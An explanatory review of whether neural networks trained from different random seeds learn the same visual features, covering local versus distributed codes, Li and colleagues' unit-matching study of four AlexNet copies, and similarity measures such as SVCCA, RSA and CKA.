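# Local and distributed visual features across independently trained neural networks

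## What would make a visual feature local or distributed?

A neural network for vision is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns an answer about the image, usually a score for each category on a fixed list. It consists of a series of layers, each made up of many small computing elements called units. Each unit turns the numbers it receives from the layer below into an output called its activation. The network learns these computations through training, which starts from random weights (the strengths of the connections between units) and adjusts them gradually until the network labels a large collection of example images well.

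Two runs of the same training procedure end with different weights because their starting weights are random. A number called the seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training images. Networks that differ only in their seed tend to reach almost the same accuracy. They may have learned the same edges, textures and object parts, or different image properties that work equally well. They may also both represent fur, for example, but one with a single unit and the other with a pattern across thirty. Anyone who hopes to explain a network unit by unit needs to know which of these is true, because we can learn little about vision networks in general from a unit that appears in only one run.

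### Units, features and the space of activity

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map with one value for every position. In *Convergent Learning*, an early comparison of four networks with different seeds, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) count each channel as one unit. The first layer of their network has 96 channels, each with values at 55 × 55 positions. In its last layers, which are fully connected, a unit is a single neuron that receives input from every unit in the layer below and has one value per image.

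A feature is a property of the image that a layer's activity represents, such as a vertical edge, a patch of fur, or a wheel. This definition doesn't specify how many units it takes to represent a feature.

Suppose a researcher shows P images to a fully connected layer of N units and records the activations in a table H with N rows and P columns. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, read such a table in two ways. Each column holds the whole layer's response to one image, and each row holds one unit's activity across all the images. The columns can be treated as points in a space with one axis per unit, where each image's position along an axis is that unit's activation. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction in this space, and images with more of the property lie further along it.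 A single unit carries the feature if this direction lies along an axis, while several units carry it together if the direction runs between axes.

The axes are only one of many possible bases, or sets of directions, for describing the activity. Khosla and Williams (2023) illustrate this in *Soft Matching Distance* with three neurons that respond to a stimulus varying along a single dimension. Their joint activity traces a curve in three-dimensional space. Rotating the curve preserves its shape but gives the individual neurons quite different response profiles, or tuning curves. A rotation Q replaces H with QH, but the table of similarities between images, HᵀH, does not change, because (QH)ᵀ(QH) = HᵀQᵀQH = HᵀH. A comparison of two networks that uses only HᵀH can therefore show that they arrange images alike, but not whether their individual units respond alike.

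### One unit per thing, or a pattern over many

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986) gave the argument over single units the terms that people still use. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements, each of which helps represent many entities. They granted that local codes are easier to understand, but argued that distributed codes are more efficient and generalise better. Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same units, the weight changes that store this fact also strengthen the network's prediction that gorillas like onions. With one unit per species, the designer has to add a mechanism that spreads activity from one unit to its neighbours to get the same effect.

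Neuroscientists had a similar dispute. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges of one orientation, which suggested that other cells might respond to shapes, and others still to particular objects. The extreme case is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. According to Barwich (2019) in *The Value of Failure in Science*, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin coined the phrase as a joke in a lecture at MIT in 1969, at about the time the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units". In her account, neuroscientists mostly forgot the idea without ever disproving it, partly because nobody had settled whether the cell was supposed to detect one's own grandmother or any grandmother.

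*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), a study of cells in the medial temporal lobe, uses a stricter definition. A code is local if activity of one neuron above some threshold indicates the presence of one entity exclusively, and distributed if an observer must read several or many neurons to tell that the entity is present. The paper also points out that a neuron with a truly local code for a high-level concept would stay silent for nearly every stimulus, so testing it directly would take thousands of conceptually distinct stimuli. Recordings from patients have revealed very selective cells. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe one that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren, who like Mr. T had acted in the *Rocky* films, but not for Sylvester Stallone. This cell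 is far more selective than most, but it fails the strict definition because it responds to more than one person. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think the hippocampus uses a sparse code, in which few cells respond to any one thing, and the neocortex uses more distributed codes.

*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) reports that researchers generally assumed artificial neural networks use distributed codes in all situations, and rarely tested this assumption. Its experiments on simple networks found local codes under some conditions. Whether a feature is local or distributed is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between layers, or between features within one layer.

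### Why the numbering of units means nothing

To check whether two networks share a unit, one might compare unit 17 of the first with unit 17 of the second. This cannot work, and the reason is visible in the formula for a network with one hidden layer, in the form that Theiss and colleagues use:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here x is the input, wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ is a constant offset, aⱼ holds the outgoing weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Because the output is a sum over units, their order doesn't matter. Swapping units 17 and 40, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network computing the same function.

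The same holds at any depth, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes. Let P be a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries of a list. Multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by P produces the same activations in a new order, because σ acts on each number separately. Multiplying the next layer's weights by Pᵀ on the input side then undoes the reordering, because PᵀP is the identity. A layer of 96 units has 96! orderings, roughly 10¹⁵⁰, that all give the same function. The random starting weights do not favour any ordering, so across runs the detector for vertical edges is no more likely to end up at one position in the layer than at another.

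The scale of a unit's activations is also arbitrary in ReLU networks. If a unit's incoming weights and offset are multiplied by a positive constant and its outgoing weights are divided by the same constant, the network still computes the same function. Li and colleagues therefore compare units by correlation, which subtracts each unit's mean activation and divides by its standard deviation, so that only the pattern of highs and lows over the images matters.

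By contrast, a rotated layer would generally need a different nonlinearity to compute the same function, because σ acts on each unit separately and σ(Qz) therefore differs from Qσ(z) for most rotations Q. This makes the unit axes special to the architecture, but training may or may not place features on them.

### The same information on different axes

If we ignore ordering and scale, the old dispute is about whether two networks' layers carry the same information and whether they carry it on the same axes. Khosla and Williams sum up the opposing camps with the slogans "geometry is all you need" and "tuning matters". A comparison of geometry may freely rotate one network's activity to fit the other's, while a comparison of tuning may only reorder its units.

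*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) formally defines two kinds of alignment between layers. Two layers have weak alignment if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset) turns the activity of one into the activity of the other without losing information. They have strong alignment if the map also sends each axis of one layer to a single axis of the other, up to reordering and rescaling. This report uses the plainer names "linear alignment" and "axis alignment". Axis alignment implies linear alignment, but a two-unit example shows that the converse is false.

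Let network A have two units with activations f1 and f2, statistically independent over the images, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Say that f1 tracks wheels and f2 tracks faces. Let network B have the units

b1 = (f1 + f2)/√2 and b2 = (f1 − f2)/√2.

Both of B's units also have variance 1, so the correlation of f1 with b1 equals the covariance of f1 with (f1 + f2)/√2. Since f1 and f2 are independent, the f2 term contributes nothing, which leaves 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other pairs have correlations of the same size, with a minus sign for f2 and b2. So no unit in A has a true counterpart in B. A matching, which pairs each unit of A with a different unit of B so that total similarity is highest, reaches an average correlation of at most 0.71. Axis alignment therefore fails, but linear alignment is perfect, because the two equations above predict B from A without error and the reverse map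 is just as simple, f1 = (b1 + b2)/√2 and f2 = (b1 − b2)/√2. Geometrically, B has A's cloud of points with the axes turned by 45 degrees and one of them flipped.

In larger mixtures, a unit that adds n independent features with equal weight and unit variance has a correlation of 1/√n with each feature, because the sum has a standard deviation of √n. That gives 0.5 for four features, 0.32 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. Features in photographs are seldom independent. If every pair has correlation ρ, the value becomes √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n), so with ten features and a modest ρ of 0.2, each correlates 0.53 with the mixture instead of 0.32. A middling correlation between units of two networks is therefore ambiguous. It may come from a mixture of features that both networks represent, or from two different features that happen to occur in the same images. Telling these apart requires testing how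 well many units of the other network together predict the unit.

Codes can also be graded by how many units of one network are needed to predict a unit's activation in another. Li and colleagues take a close one-to-one match as a sign of a local code. They reason that something about that dimension leads different networks to learn it again. If one unit is not enough but a few predict the activation well, they call the code slightly distributed. If the prediction needed a dense combination of most of the layer, they would call the code fully distributed, and each unit would be only one of many directions that jointly span the space.

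Inferring a network's code from its agreement with other networks can go wrong. Suppose a third network C also has a unit (f1 + f2)/√2. It matches b1 with a correlation of 1, although both units respond to both wheels and faces. Li and colleagues mention detectors for this pair, which visualisation methods had revealed. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A match shows that two runs found the same axis, but we need separate evidence, about the images that drive the unit, to show that the axis stands for one thing. We also cannot tell from the correlations in the two-unit example which network mixes features, since the units within each network are uncorrelated and f1 could equally be described as a mixture of b1 and b2. A's code counts as local only because we took wheels and faces to be the features.

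### Two meanings of "rare"

The word "rare" also has two meanings in this literature. Li and colleagues call a filter rare when one network learned it and another did not. Elsewhere, a rare feature is one that few images contain. The term "seed-specific" fits the first meaning, and "infrequent" fits the second.

How often a feature appears in the data and how many networks learn it can vary separately. A feature that distinguishes one of a thousand object categories may be present in about one image in a thousand, yet every network may learn it because identifying that category requires it. Some blend of texture and colour might be active in half of all images but learned in only one training run out of ten. The two quantities can also be related. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) records which features each model in a collection has learned and which data points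 contain them, and reports a relation between the number of data points with a feature and the number of models that learned it. It proposes that more models learn a feature when the feature is more likely to appear in the data.

It is also harder to measure whether a rare feature is shared. If a feature occurs in ten images of a large test set, the correlation between two units that carry it depends almost entirely on those ten images, and a small difference in how the units respond to them can make a shared feature look seed-specific.

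## What did the first comparison of four networks find?

Li and colleagues had practical reasons for asking whether networks with different seeds learn the same features. Engineers who train copies of a network in parallel on several machines get poor results if they simply average the copies' weights occasionally. Li and colleagues suggested that averaging might work better if engineers first identified which units correspond. They also suggested that if the copies learn different features, combining them in an ensemble might raise accuracy.

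In a preliminary version of this work for a workshop in December 2015, Li and colleagues paired units one to one and sorted them into clusters. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2016, they added a method for predicting one unit from several others. Their claim about local and distributed codes first appeared in the 2016 version and depends heavily on the added method.

### Four copies of AlexNet

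Li and colleagues trained four networks, Net1 to Net4, from four random starting points. Their design was close to AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones (fc6 to fc8). AlexNet's designers had split the network across two graphics processors, so each channel in conv2, conv4 and conv5 was connected to only half of the channels in the layer below. This wiring sorts channels into groups before training begins. Li and colleagues wanted to study only the groups that training produces, so they connected every channel to all the channels in the layer below.

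The training data came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 categories. On separate validation images, the four networks gave the correct category the highest score for 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of images, close to the original AlexNet's 59.3%. Any differences between their features had almost no effect on accuracy.

Li and colleagues then ran the whole validation set through each network and recorded the activations. For a convolutional channel, each position in each image counted as a separate sample, so a conv1 channel gives 3,025 samples per image. If X is the activation of a unit in one network and Y that of a unit in another, their similarity is the correlation

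r = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y)

where E is the average over all samples, and μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. They compared units only within the same layer. For conv1, with 96 channels, this gives a table of 9,216 correlations between two networks, and for conv3, with 384 channels, a table of 147,456.

The two activations in each sample come from the same position in the same image, so small differences in position can lower the correlation. If two channels detected the same vertical edge, but one detected it a few pixels further left, they would correlate less than you would expect from looking at their filters.

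Li and colleagues trained four networks, but they report matching and clustering results for only one pair, Net1 and Net2, and only for the convolutional layers.

### Pairing the units

Semi-matching, the simpler of the two pairing methods, pairs each unit in Net1 with the most correlated unit in Net2, so several Net1 units can share a partner. Matching gives each unit a different partner and chooses the pairs to maximize their total correlation.

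Semi-matching and matching can pair units differently. Suppose unit a of Net1 correlates 0.9 with unit x of Net2 and 0.2 with unit y, while unit b correlates 0.8 with x and 0.3 with y. Semi-matching pairs both a and b with x. Matching can use x only once, so it pairs a with x and b with y, for a total correlation of 1.2, because pairing a with y and b with x would total only 1.0. This lowers b's correlation from 0.8 to 0.3, even though Net2 has a unit much like b.

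In conv1, the two methods gave most units the same partner, especially the units with the highest correlations. The best pairs had correlations near 1, and the image patches that most strongly excited one unit looked almost the same as those for the other. The lowest-ranked units had a correlation of only about 0.3 with even their best available partner. Where the methods disagreed, the matching often gave a unit a much less correlated partner, as it did for unit b. Li and colleagues suspected that the two networks sometimes use different numbers of units for the same part of the visual world. If Net1 has six filters for human faces and Net2 has five, the matching has to give one of the six an almost unrelated partner.

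They also counted the units in Net1 that had no partner in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The last column converts their percentages into approximate numbers of units.

| Layer | Channels | Share with no partner above 0.5 | Number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

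Agreement between single units therefore falls steeply after the first layer and partly recovers in conv5. Li and colleagues also describe the average correlation as highest in conv1 and conv5 and lower in between. This is hard to reconcile with the counts, in which conv2 and conv3 both do better than conv5. Conv4 does worst on both measures.

One worry about these numbers is that correlation only picks up straight-line relationships. If X were symmetric around zero and Y were equal to X², their correlation would be zero although X completely determines Y. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one activation by knowing the other:

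I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of activation levels a and b. If the units are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. To estimate the probabilities, they took 60,000 random activation samples and sorted each unit's values into bins that each held 5% of the values, plus a separate bin for the many values at or near zero.

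When mutual information replaced correlation as the measure of similarity, seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same, and the best and worst matches looked much alike under both measures. This suggests that correlation was a reasonable choice for the early layers. But Li and colleagues show these matches only for conv1 and conv2, and most of the units without a good partner are deeper in the network. Mutual information between two single units also can't reveal a feature that several units of Net2 carry jointly.

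### Predicting one unit from several

Li and colleagues trained a mapping layer to test whether several units in one network can together predict a unit in the other that has no single match. Let x be the list of activations in one network's layer at some position in an image, and y the corresponding list for the other network. The mapping layer predicts y as Wx, where W is a square matrix of weights that is the same at every position. A one-to-one matching is the special case in which W is a permutation matrix.

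Training looks for the W that minimises

(average of ‖y − Wx‖²) + λ Σ |W_ij|

The first term is the prediction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes small and large weights toward zero with equal strength, so weights that barely improve the prediction become exactly zero. The prediction can use every unit in the layer when λ = 0, and it uses fewer as λ increases. Statisticians call this method the LASSO.

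Li and colleagues first rescaled every channel to the same variance. Without this step, the few channels with very large activations would have dominated the error, and the mapping layer would have predicted them well at the expense of the rest. They reported these errors after 4,500 training steps:

| Layer | λ = 0 | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
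| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 10⁻³ set most weights to zero but left the error close to that of the unpenalised fit. The conv2 fit then used an average of 2.5 units to predict each unit of the other network. For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a somewhat stronger penalty of 10⁻²·⁶, which left an average of 4.7 units and gave an error of 0.235. In conv3 to conv5, the predictions were poor even without a penalty. Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why, and left these layers out of the rest of the analysis.

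The predictions they kept can be judged against a baseline that predicts zero for everything. They trained the networks with Caffe, an open-source software library whose *Euclidean Loss Layer* computes half of the average squared distance between prediction and target. Each target had a length of about 1 after the rescaling, so the baseline's error would be about 0.5 if the mapping layers used this standard loss. The errors under the strongest penalty are consistent with this, because nearly all the weights had gone to zero and the errors were all close to 0.5.

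On this assumption, the share of the variance that a mapping layer explains is roughly 1 − error/0.5. The 4.7-unit map for conv1 explains about 53% of the variance, but the 2.5-unit map for conv2 explains only about 22%. Small groups of units in one network therefore predict some, but not most, of the variation in the other network's conv2 units. Weakening the penalty from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ raises the conv2 figure to about 33%, which suggests that the units dropped under the stronger penalty carried useful information.

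The unpenalised fits (λ = 0) also have suspiciously high errors. They can use any weights, including those found under a penalty, so their error on the training data should be the lowest. But the fits with λ = 10⁻⁴ have lower errors in all five layers, and in conv5 even the fit with the strongest penalty, which uses almost no information from the other network, does slightly better. Overfitting could explain this if Li and colleagues measured the error on new images. But W has at most 147,456 weights, and every image provides many positions to fit them on, so it seems more likely that training had not finished.

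Li and colleagues fitted the mapping layers by stochastic gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps on small batches of data. The developers of Caffe warn that this is "certainly not the best way to solve linear least squares problems", a class that includes the unpenalised fit. The failure in conv3 to conv5 may therefore be due more to the fitting than to the networks. Li and colleagues listed both a suboptimal mapping layer and representations unique to each network as possible causes.

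### Finding groups that correspond

If a few units in one network predict a few in the other, it should be possible to find these groups of units. Li and colleagues tried to find them with two clustering methods.

The first, hierarchical clustering, starts from the mapping weights. For a layer with s channels, they built a table with 2s rows and 2s columns that covers the units of both networks:

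B = [ I  W ; Wᵀ  I ]

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The procedure finds the largest entry off the diagonal and joins the two corresponding units into a cluster. It then repeats this with the next largest entry, comparing clusters by the average weight between their members, until all the units are in one cluster. For the 192 conv1 units across two networks, this takes 191 steps.

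Most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from Net1 and one from Net2. Li and colleagues read these as the pairs that best predict each other, but B almost guarantees mixed pairs because its identity blocks put a zero between any two units of the same network, so any positive weight between the networks takes precedence. The larger clusters are more informative. Li and colleagues show two from conv1 in which four units from each network seem to span the same four-dimensional subspace.

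Spectral clustering, their second method, starts from correlations instead of mapping weights, and it includes the correlations within each network. Let C be the table of all these correlations, with those below a threshold removed, and let D be a diagonal table holding the sum of each row of C. The method works with L = D − C, known as the graph Laplacian. The reason is visible if we assign a number v_j to every unit and compute

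vᵀLv = ½ Σ C_jk (v_j − v_k)²

This quantity is small when strongly correlated units receive similar numbers. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the mutually perpendicular assignments that make it smallest. Each unit's entries in these eigenvectors serve as its coordinates, and the k-means algorithm then groups units that lie close together. Li and colleagues asked for 40 clusters in conv1 and 100 in each of the other layers, and split any that were too large.

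In conv1, the clusters grouped edge detectors of the same orientation from both networks, such as 135° or 45° diagonals, and some blobs of colour. In conv2, units 89, 90, 134 and 226 of Net1 clustered with units 2, 39 and 83 of Net2, and all seven responded to green objects. Because Net1 has four of these units and Net2 has three, a one-to-one matching must pair one of the four with a unit outside the cluster, as Li and colleagues had suspected from the matching results. Another conv2 cluster had three units from each network that responded to red and magenta objects. Some clusters contained units from only one network.

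Li and colleagues concluded from such groups that units span low-dimensional subspaces common to several networks, while the particular axes within each subspace differ. The evidence is suggestive at best. Their example for conv2 used a correlation threshold of only 0.2, and they inferred a common subject largely by looking at the patches that excite each unit most. Units that all respond to green objects may still differ in what else they respond to, and grouping them doesn't test whether the four units of Net1 can reproduce the activity of the three in Net2. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, called these group-level methods "somewhat heuristic" and replaced them with an exact definition of when two groups of units span the same space. Hopcroft was an author of both papers.

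### From matches to a verdict on codes

By their criteria, Li and colleagues counted the near-perfect pairs as signs of a local code, since two runs that used arbitrary directions would rarely put the same one on a single unit. They suggest that a direction that both runs put on a single unit may be especially important or especially independent of the others. They counted the units that only a small group of units could predict as slightly distributed. Since conv1 and conv2 contain both kinds of unit, they concluded that these layers mix the two codes.

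A fully distributed code would have produced a different pattern. If the conv1 activity of Net2 were a random rotation of that of Net1, and the 96 units of Net1 were uncorrelated and had equal variance, each unit of Net2 would be a weighted sum of all 96, with weights of typical size 1/√96, or about 0.10. Its strongest correlation with any single unit of Net1 would be about 0.25. A well-trained mapping layer without a penalty would predict Net2 perfectly, but the error would rise as soon as the penalty began to remove weights, because no small set of weights would account for most of the prediction. The near-perfect pairs in conv1 rule this out for at least part of that layer.

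The argument is weaker for middling correlations, partly because units in real networks are correlated with one another. Arbitrary axes can then match with correlations well above 0.25, and Li and colleagues did not measure how far above. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, later measured this for several newer vision networks by randomly rotating one network's activity before matching its units to another's. In ResNet50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, the rotation lowered the highest matching score of any layer only from 0.791 to 0.739, and the lowest from 0.225 to 0.143. A high average correlation can therefore arise in some layers even when the axes of one network are arbitrary. Kapoor and colleagues also tested untrained networks, a baseline that Li and colleagues lacked, and these aligned less well than trained ones.

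The threshold of 0.5 is also lenient. By the 1/√n rule, a unit that adds three independent features in equal parts has a correlation of 0.58 with each of them. A Net1 unit that responds only to vertical edges would therefore count as having a partner in Net2 even if that partner mixed vertical edges with two unrelated features. At a correlation of exactly 0.5, one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. The 83% of conv1 units with a partner above the threshold is thus an upper limit on the share that have a convincing counterpart. The true share is probably well below that, because the argument for a local code needs correlations much closer to 1.

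Even two units that match almost perfectly across networks may both respond to a mixture of features, such as wheels and faces. Li and colleagues did not determine whether networks consistently learn these mixed units because the mixtures are useful, or whether they are imperfect features that training happened to get stuck on.

The finding of a mixture of local and slightly distributed codes also applies only to the first two layers, which hold 352 of the 1,376 convolutional channels, because the mapping layers failed from conv3 onwards. Li and colleagues state this restriction in their main text but not in their abstract. Conv1 mostly detects edges and colours, whereas people who argue about whether a single unit can stand for something usually have in mind a face or a wheel. For conv2, the evidence for a slightly distributed code is weaker still if the 2.5-unit map really explains only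 about a fifth of the variance. The rest could be specific to each network, related in a nonlinear way, or spread over more units than the penalty allowed.

### Average activity and "rare" filters

Li and colleagues did use all four networks for one result, a comparison of the units' average activity. They ranked the units in each layer by mean activation and plotted the values in order. Within a layer, the most active unit's mean was ten to a hundred times the least active unit's. Yet the curves for the four networks were nearly the same, except for the few most active units. In conv2, for example, the highest mean ranged from 49 to 120 across the networks.

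Such curves can coincide even when the networks' features differ, because ranking the units discards what each one detects. The most active units did differ between networks. The two most active conv1 filters in Net1 responded to plain areas of black or light blue, but none of the top eight in Net2 or Net3 did. The most active edge detector was horizontal in Net1 and Net4 but vertical in Net2 and Net3. A conv2 unit for horizontal lines had a mean activation of 121.8 in Net1, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 had means of about 27. The same feature can evidently have very different activation strengths in different networks, which supports the decision to compare units by correlation.

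In conv1, filters for broad, smooth patterns had higher mean activations than filters for fine detail. Li and colleagues attribute this to natural images, in which broad patterns carry more energy. In conv2, the least active units seemed to respond to specific things that few images contain.

Such features are infrequent, whereas the filters that Li and colleagues call "rare and not always learned" are seed-specific. Their evidence is that some units of Net1 correlate poorly with everything in Net2. Net2 may still represent the same features across several units, as Li and colleagues concede in a caption, where they write that the other network did not learn them "at least not by a single neuron". Some may also be infrequent features, for which the correlation is unreliable.

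Even if every unmatched unit did carry a feature that Net2 lacks, comparing a single pair of networks couldn't show that the feature is rare. Suppose that each conv1 feature turns up in 83% of training runs, independently of the others. About 17% of the units in Net1 would then lack a counterpart in Net2, which is the share that Li and colleagues found, even though every feature was common. The figure could also be the same if every run learned a core of features and hardly any run learned the features in a much smaller set. Separating these possibilities requires following individual features across many networks. Net3 and Net4 would have helped a little, but a feature that only half of all runs learn would still appear in all three of the other networks one time in eight.

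## Do different networks span the same space of features?

Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether a unit without a counterpart carried a feature that the other network lacked, or one that the other network spread over many units. One way around this is to test whether the same weighted sums of unit activity are available in both networks, whichever units they come from, since each layer passes its activity on through weighted sums. From 2017 onwards, researchers built several measures for this. Their early results seemed to contradict each other, with some suggesting that layers were nearly identical across seeds and others that they had almost nothing in common.

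### Canonical correlation

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) treat each unit as the vector of its responses to m images. A layer is then the subspace that its units' vectors span, meaning every pattern of responses that a weighted sum of those units can produce. Two layers can span the same subspace even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other.

Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per unit of the first network, with each unit's mean subtracted, and let Y be the same table for the second network. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s, finds the weights w and v that maximise

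ρ₁ = corr(Xw, Yv).

It then finds the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, which gives ρ₂, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The average of these correlations is a common similarity score. In the earlier example of wheels and faces, where linear alignment is perfect, both correlations and their average are 1.

CCA gives every direction the same weight, even those along which the layer's activity barely varies. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer A of 50 dimensions and two layers, B and C, of 200 dimensions each. Both B and C share 50 dimensions with A, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful in C. A therefore captures nearly everything that matters in B and misses most of what matters in C, yet CCA finds the same correlations in both cases. To address this, singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first uses singular value decomposition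 to find the directions along which each layer's activity varies most. It keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance and applies CCA to those.

Raghu and colleagues demonstrated SVCCA on two small networks trained from different seeds to compute four simple functions of a single number. The most active units of the two networks looked unrelated, but the leading SVCCA directions were almost identical apart from their sign. They also trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they restricted a fully connected layer of 512 units to its 25 leading SVCCA directions, the network kept nearly all its accuracy without retraining. When they kept whole units instead, they needed far more units to reach the same accuracy, whether they chose them at random or took the most active. In this layer, the directions that the two seeds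 share most closely are therefore enough for most of the classification.

Raghu and colleagues also argued that these directions are distributed. When they kept only the 100 units most important to the 20 leading directions, accuracy was lower than with the 20 directions themselves. If each direction used at most five units, 100 well-chosen units would have been enough to hold all 20, so they inferred that each direction involves at least five units on average.

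The inference holds for SVCCA directions, but these may not be features. If a network with one unit for wheels and one for faces is compared with an exact copy of itself, every weighted sum of the two units correlates perfectly with the same sum in the copy. CCA could therefore return the wheel and face axes or any other uncorrelated pair. If it returns two mixtures, they will look distributed although the code is local. The same ambiguity affects real layers wherever several canonical correlations are nearly equal.

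Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, dealt with unimportant directions by giving them less weight instead of cutting them off. Their projection-weighted CCA is

ρ_PW = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|,

where hᵢ = Xwᵢ is the i-th canonical sum in the first network and xⱼ is the response list of its unit j. A direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the units' activity. According to a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, Morcos and colleagues found that networks that generalise well resemble each other more across seeds than networks that overfit. This would make sense if there are many ways to memorise particular images and fewer ways to use what the images of a class have in common.

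### Why any wide layer can match any other

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that measures like CCA fail on wide layers. Suppose a layer has as many linearly independent units as there are images. Then some weighted sum of its units produces any possible list of responses to those images, so the layer spans the whole space of such lists. Every other such layer does too, including one full of random numbers. Measures like CCA, which are unchanged by any invertible linear map, must therefore give all these layers the same score.

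Convolutional layers easily reach this limit unless positions count as extra samples, as they did for Li and colleagues. If each position counted as a separate unit instead, the first layer of their network would have 290,400 units, more than the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

Kornblith and colleagues had a second objection, which applies to narrow layers as well as wide ones. Networks trained from different seeds tend to share the directions of largest variance, and these directions largely determine the distance between two images in a layer's representation. A measure that allows any linear map ignores how much variance each direction has, so it gives the same score to two networks that share only their largest-variance directions and to two that share only their smallest.

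### Comparing how layers arrange images

An alternative is to compare the layers' arrangements of images, as neuroscientists do in representational similarity analysis (RSA). They use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species, and to compare brains with artificial networks, where nobody knows which cell corresponds to which unit. For each network, the researcher computes the dissimilarity of every pair of images, for example

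D(i, j) = 1 − corr(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the layer's whole pattern of activity for image i. The similarity of two layers is the correlation between the entries of their two dissimilarity tables. With Euclidean distance in place of 1 − corr, rotating a layer leaves its table unchanged. With correlation distance the table may change somewhat, because the calculation subtracts each image's mean activity across units, and that mean depends on the axes.

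Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, applied RSA to copies of a small convolutional network that differed only in their starting weights and were trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. They measured a layer's consistency as the share of variance common to two copies' dissimilarity tables. Consistency fell with depth, and the intermediate and later layers differed substantially even though the copies classified about equally well. The category centres were arranged in largely the same way across copies, and most of the differences were in how individual images were arranged around those centres. Mehrer and colleagues warned neuroscientists against drawing conclusions about the brain from a single trained network and recommended using groups of networks.

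Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, also compares tables of image similarity. Its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries in a table. Apart from a constant factor, YᵀX contains the covariance of every unit in one network with every unit in the other. The sum of its squares equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), which multiplies the two networks' similarities for each pair of images and adds up the products. A comparison over all pairs of units therefore gives exactly the same number as a comparison over all pairs of images. In the wheels-and-faces example, the four covariances are each ±1/√2, their squares sum to 2, and the denominator is √2 × √2 = 2, so CKA is 1.

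Unlike CCA, CKA weights each direction by its variance. Suppose one network represents 10·f1 and f2, and another represents 10·f1 and f3, where the three features are independent with variance 1. Their mean canonical correlation is 0.5 because they share one of two directions. Their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or almost 1, because the shared direction has a hundred times the variance of each network's other direction. If they instead share only the low-variance direction, the mean canonical correlation is still 0.5, but CKA drops to about 0.0001.

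Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another and counted a success if the two were at the same depth. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which measures how well the units of one layer jointly predict those of the other, succeeded 45.4% of the time. The rates were 15.1% at best for SVCCA, 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA, and 1.4% for the mean canonical correlation.

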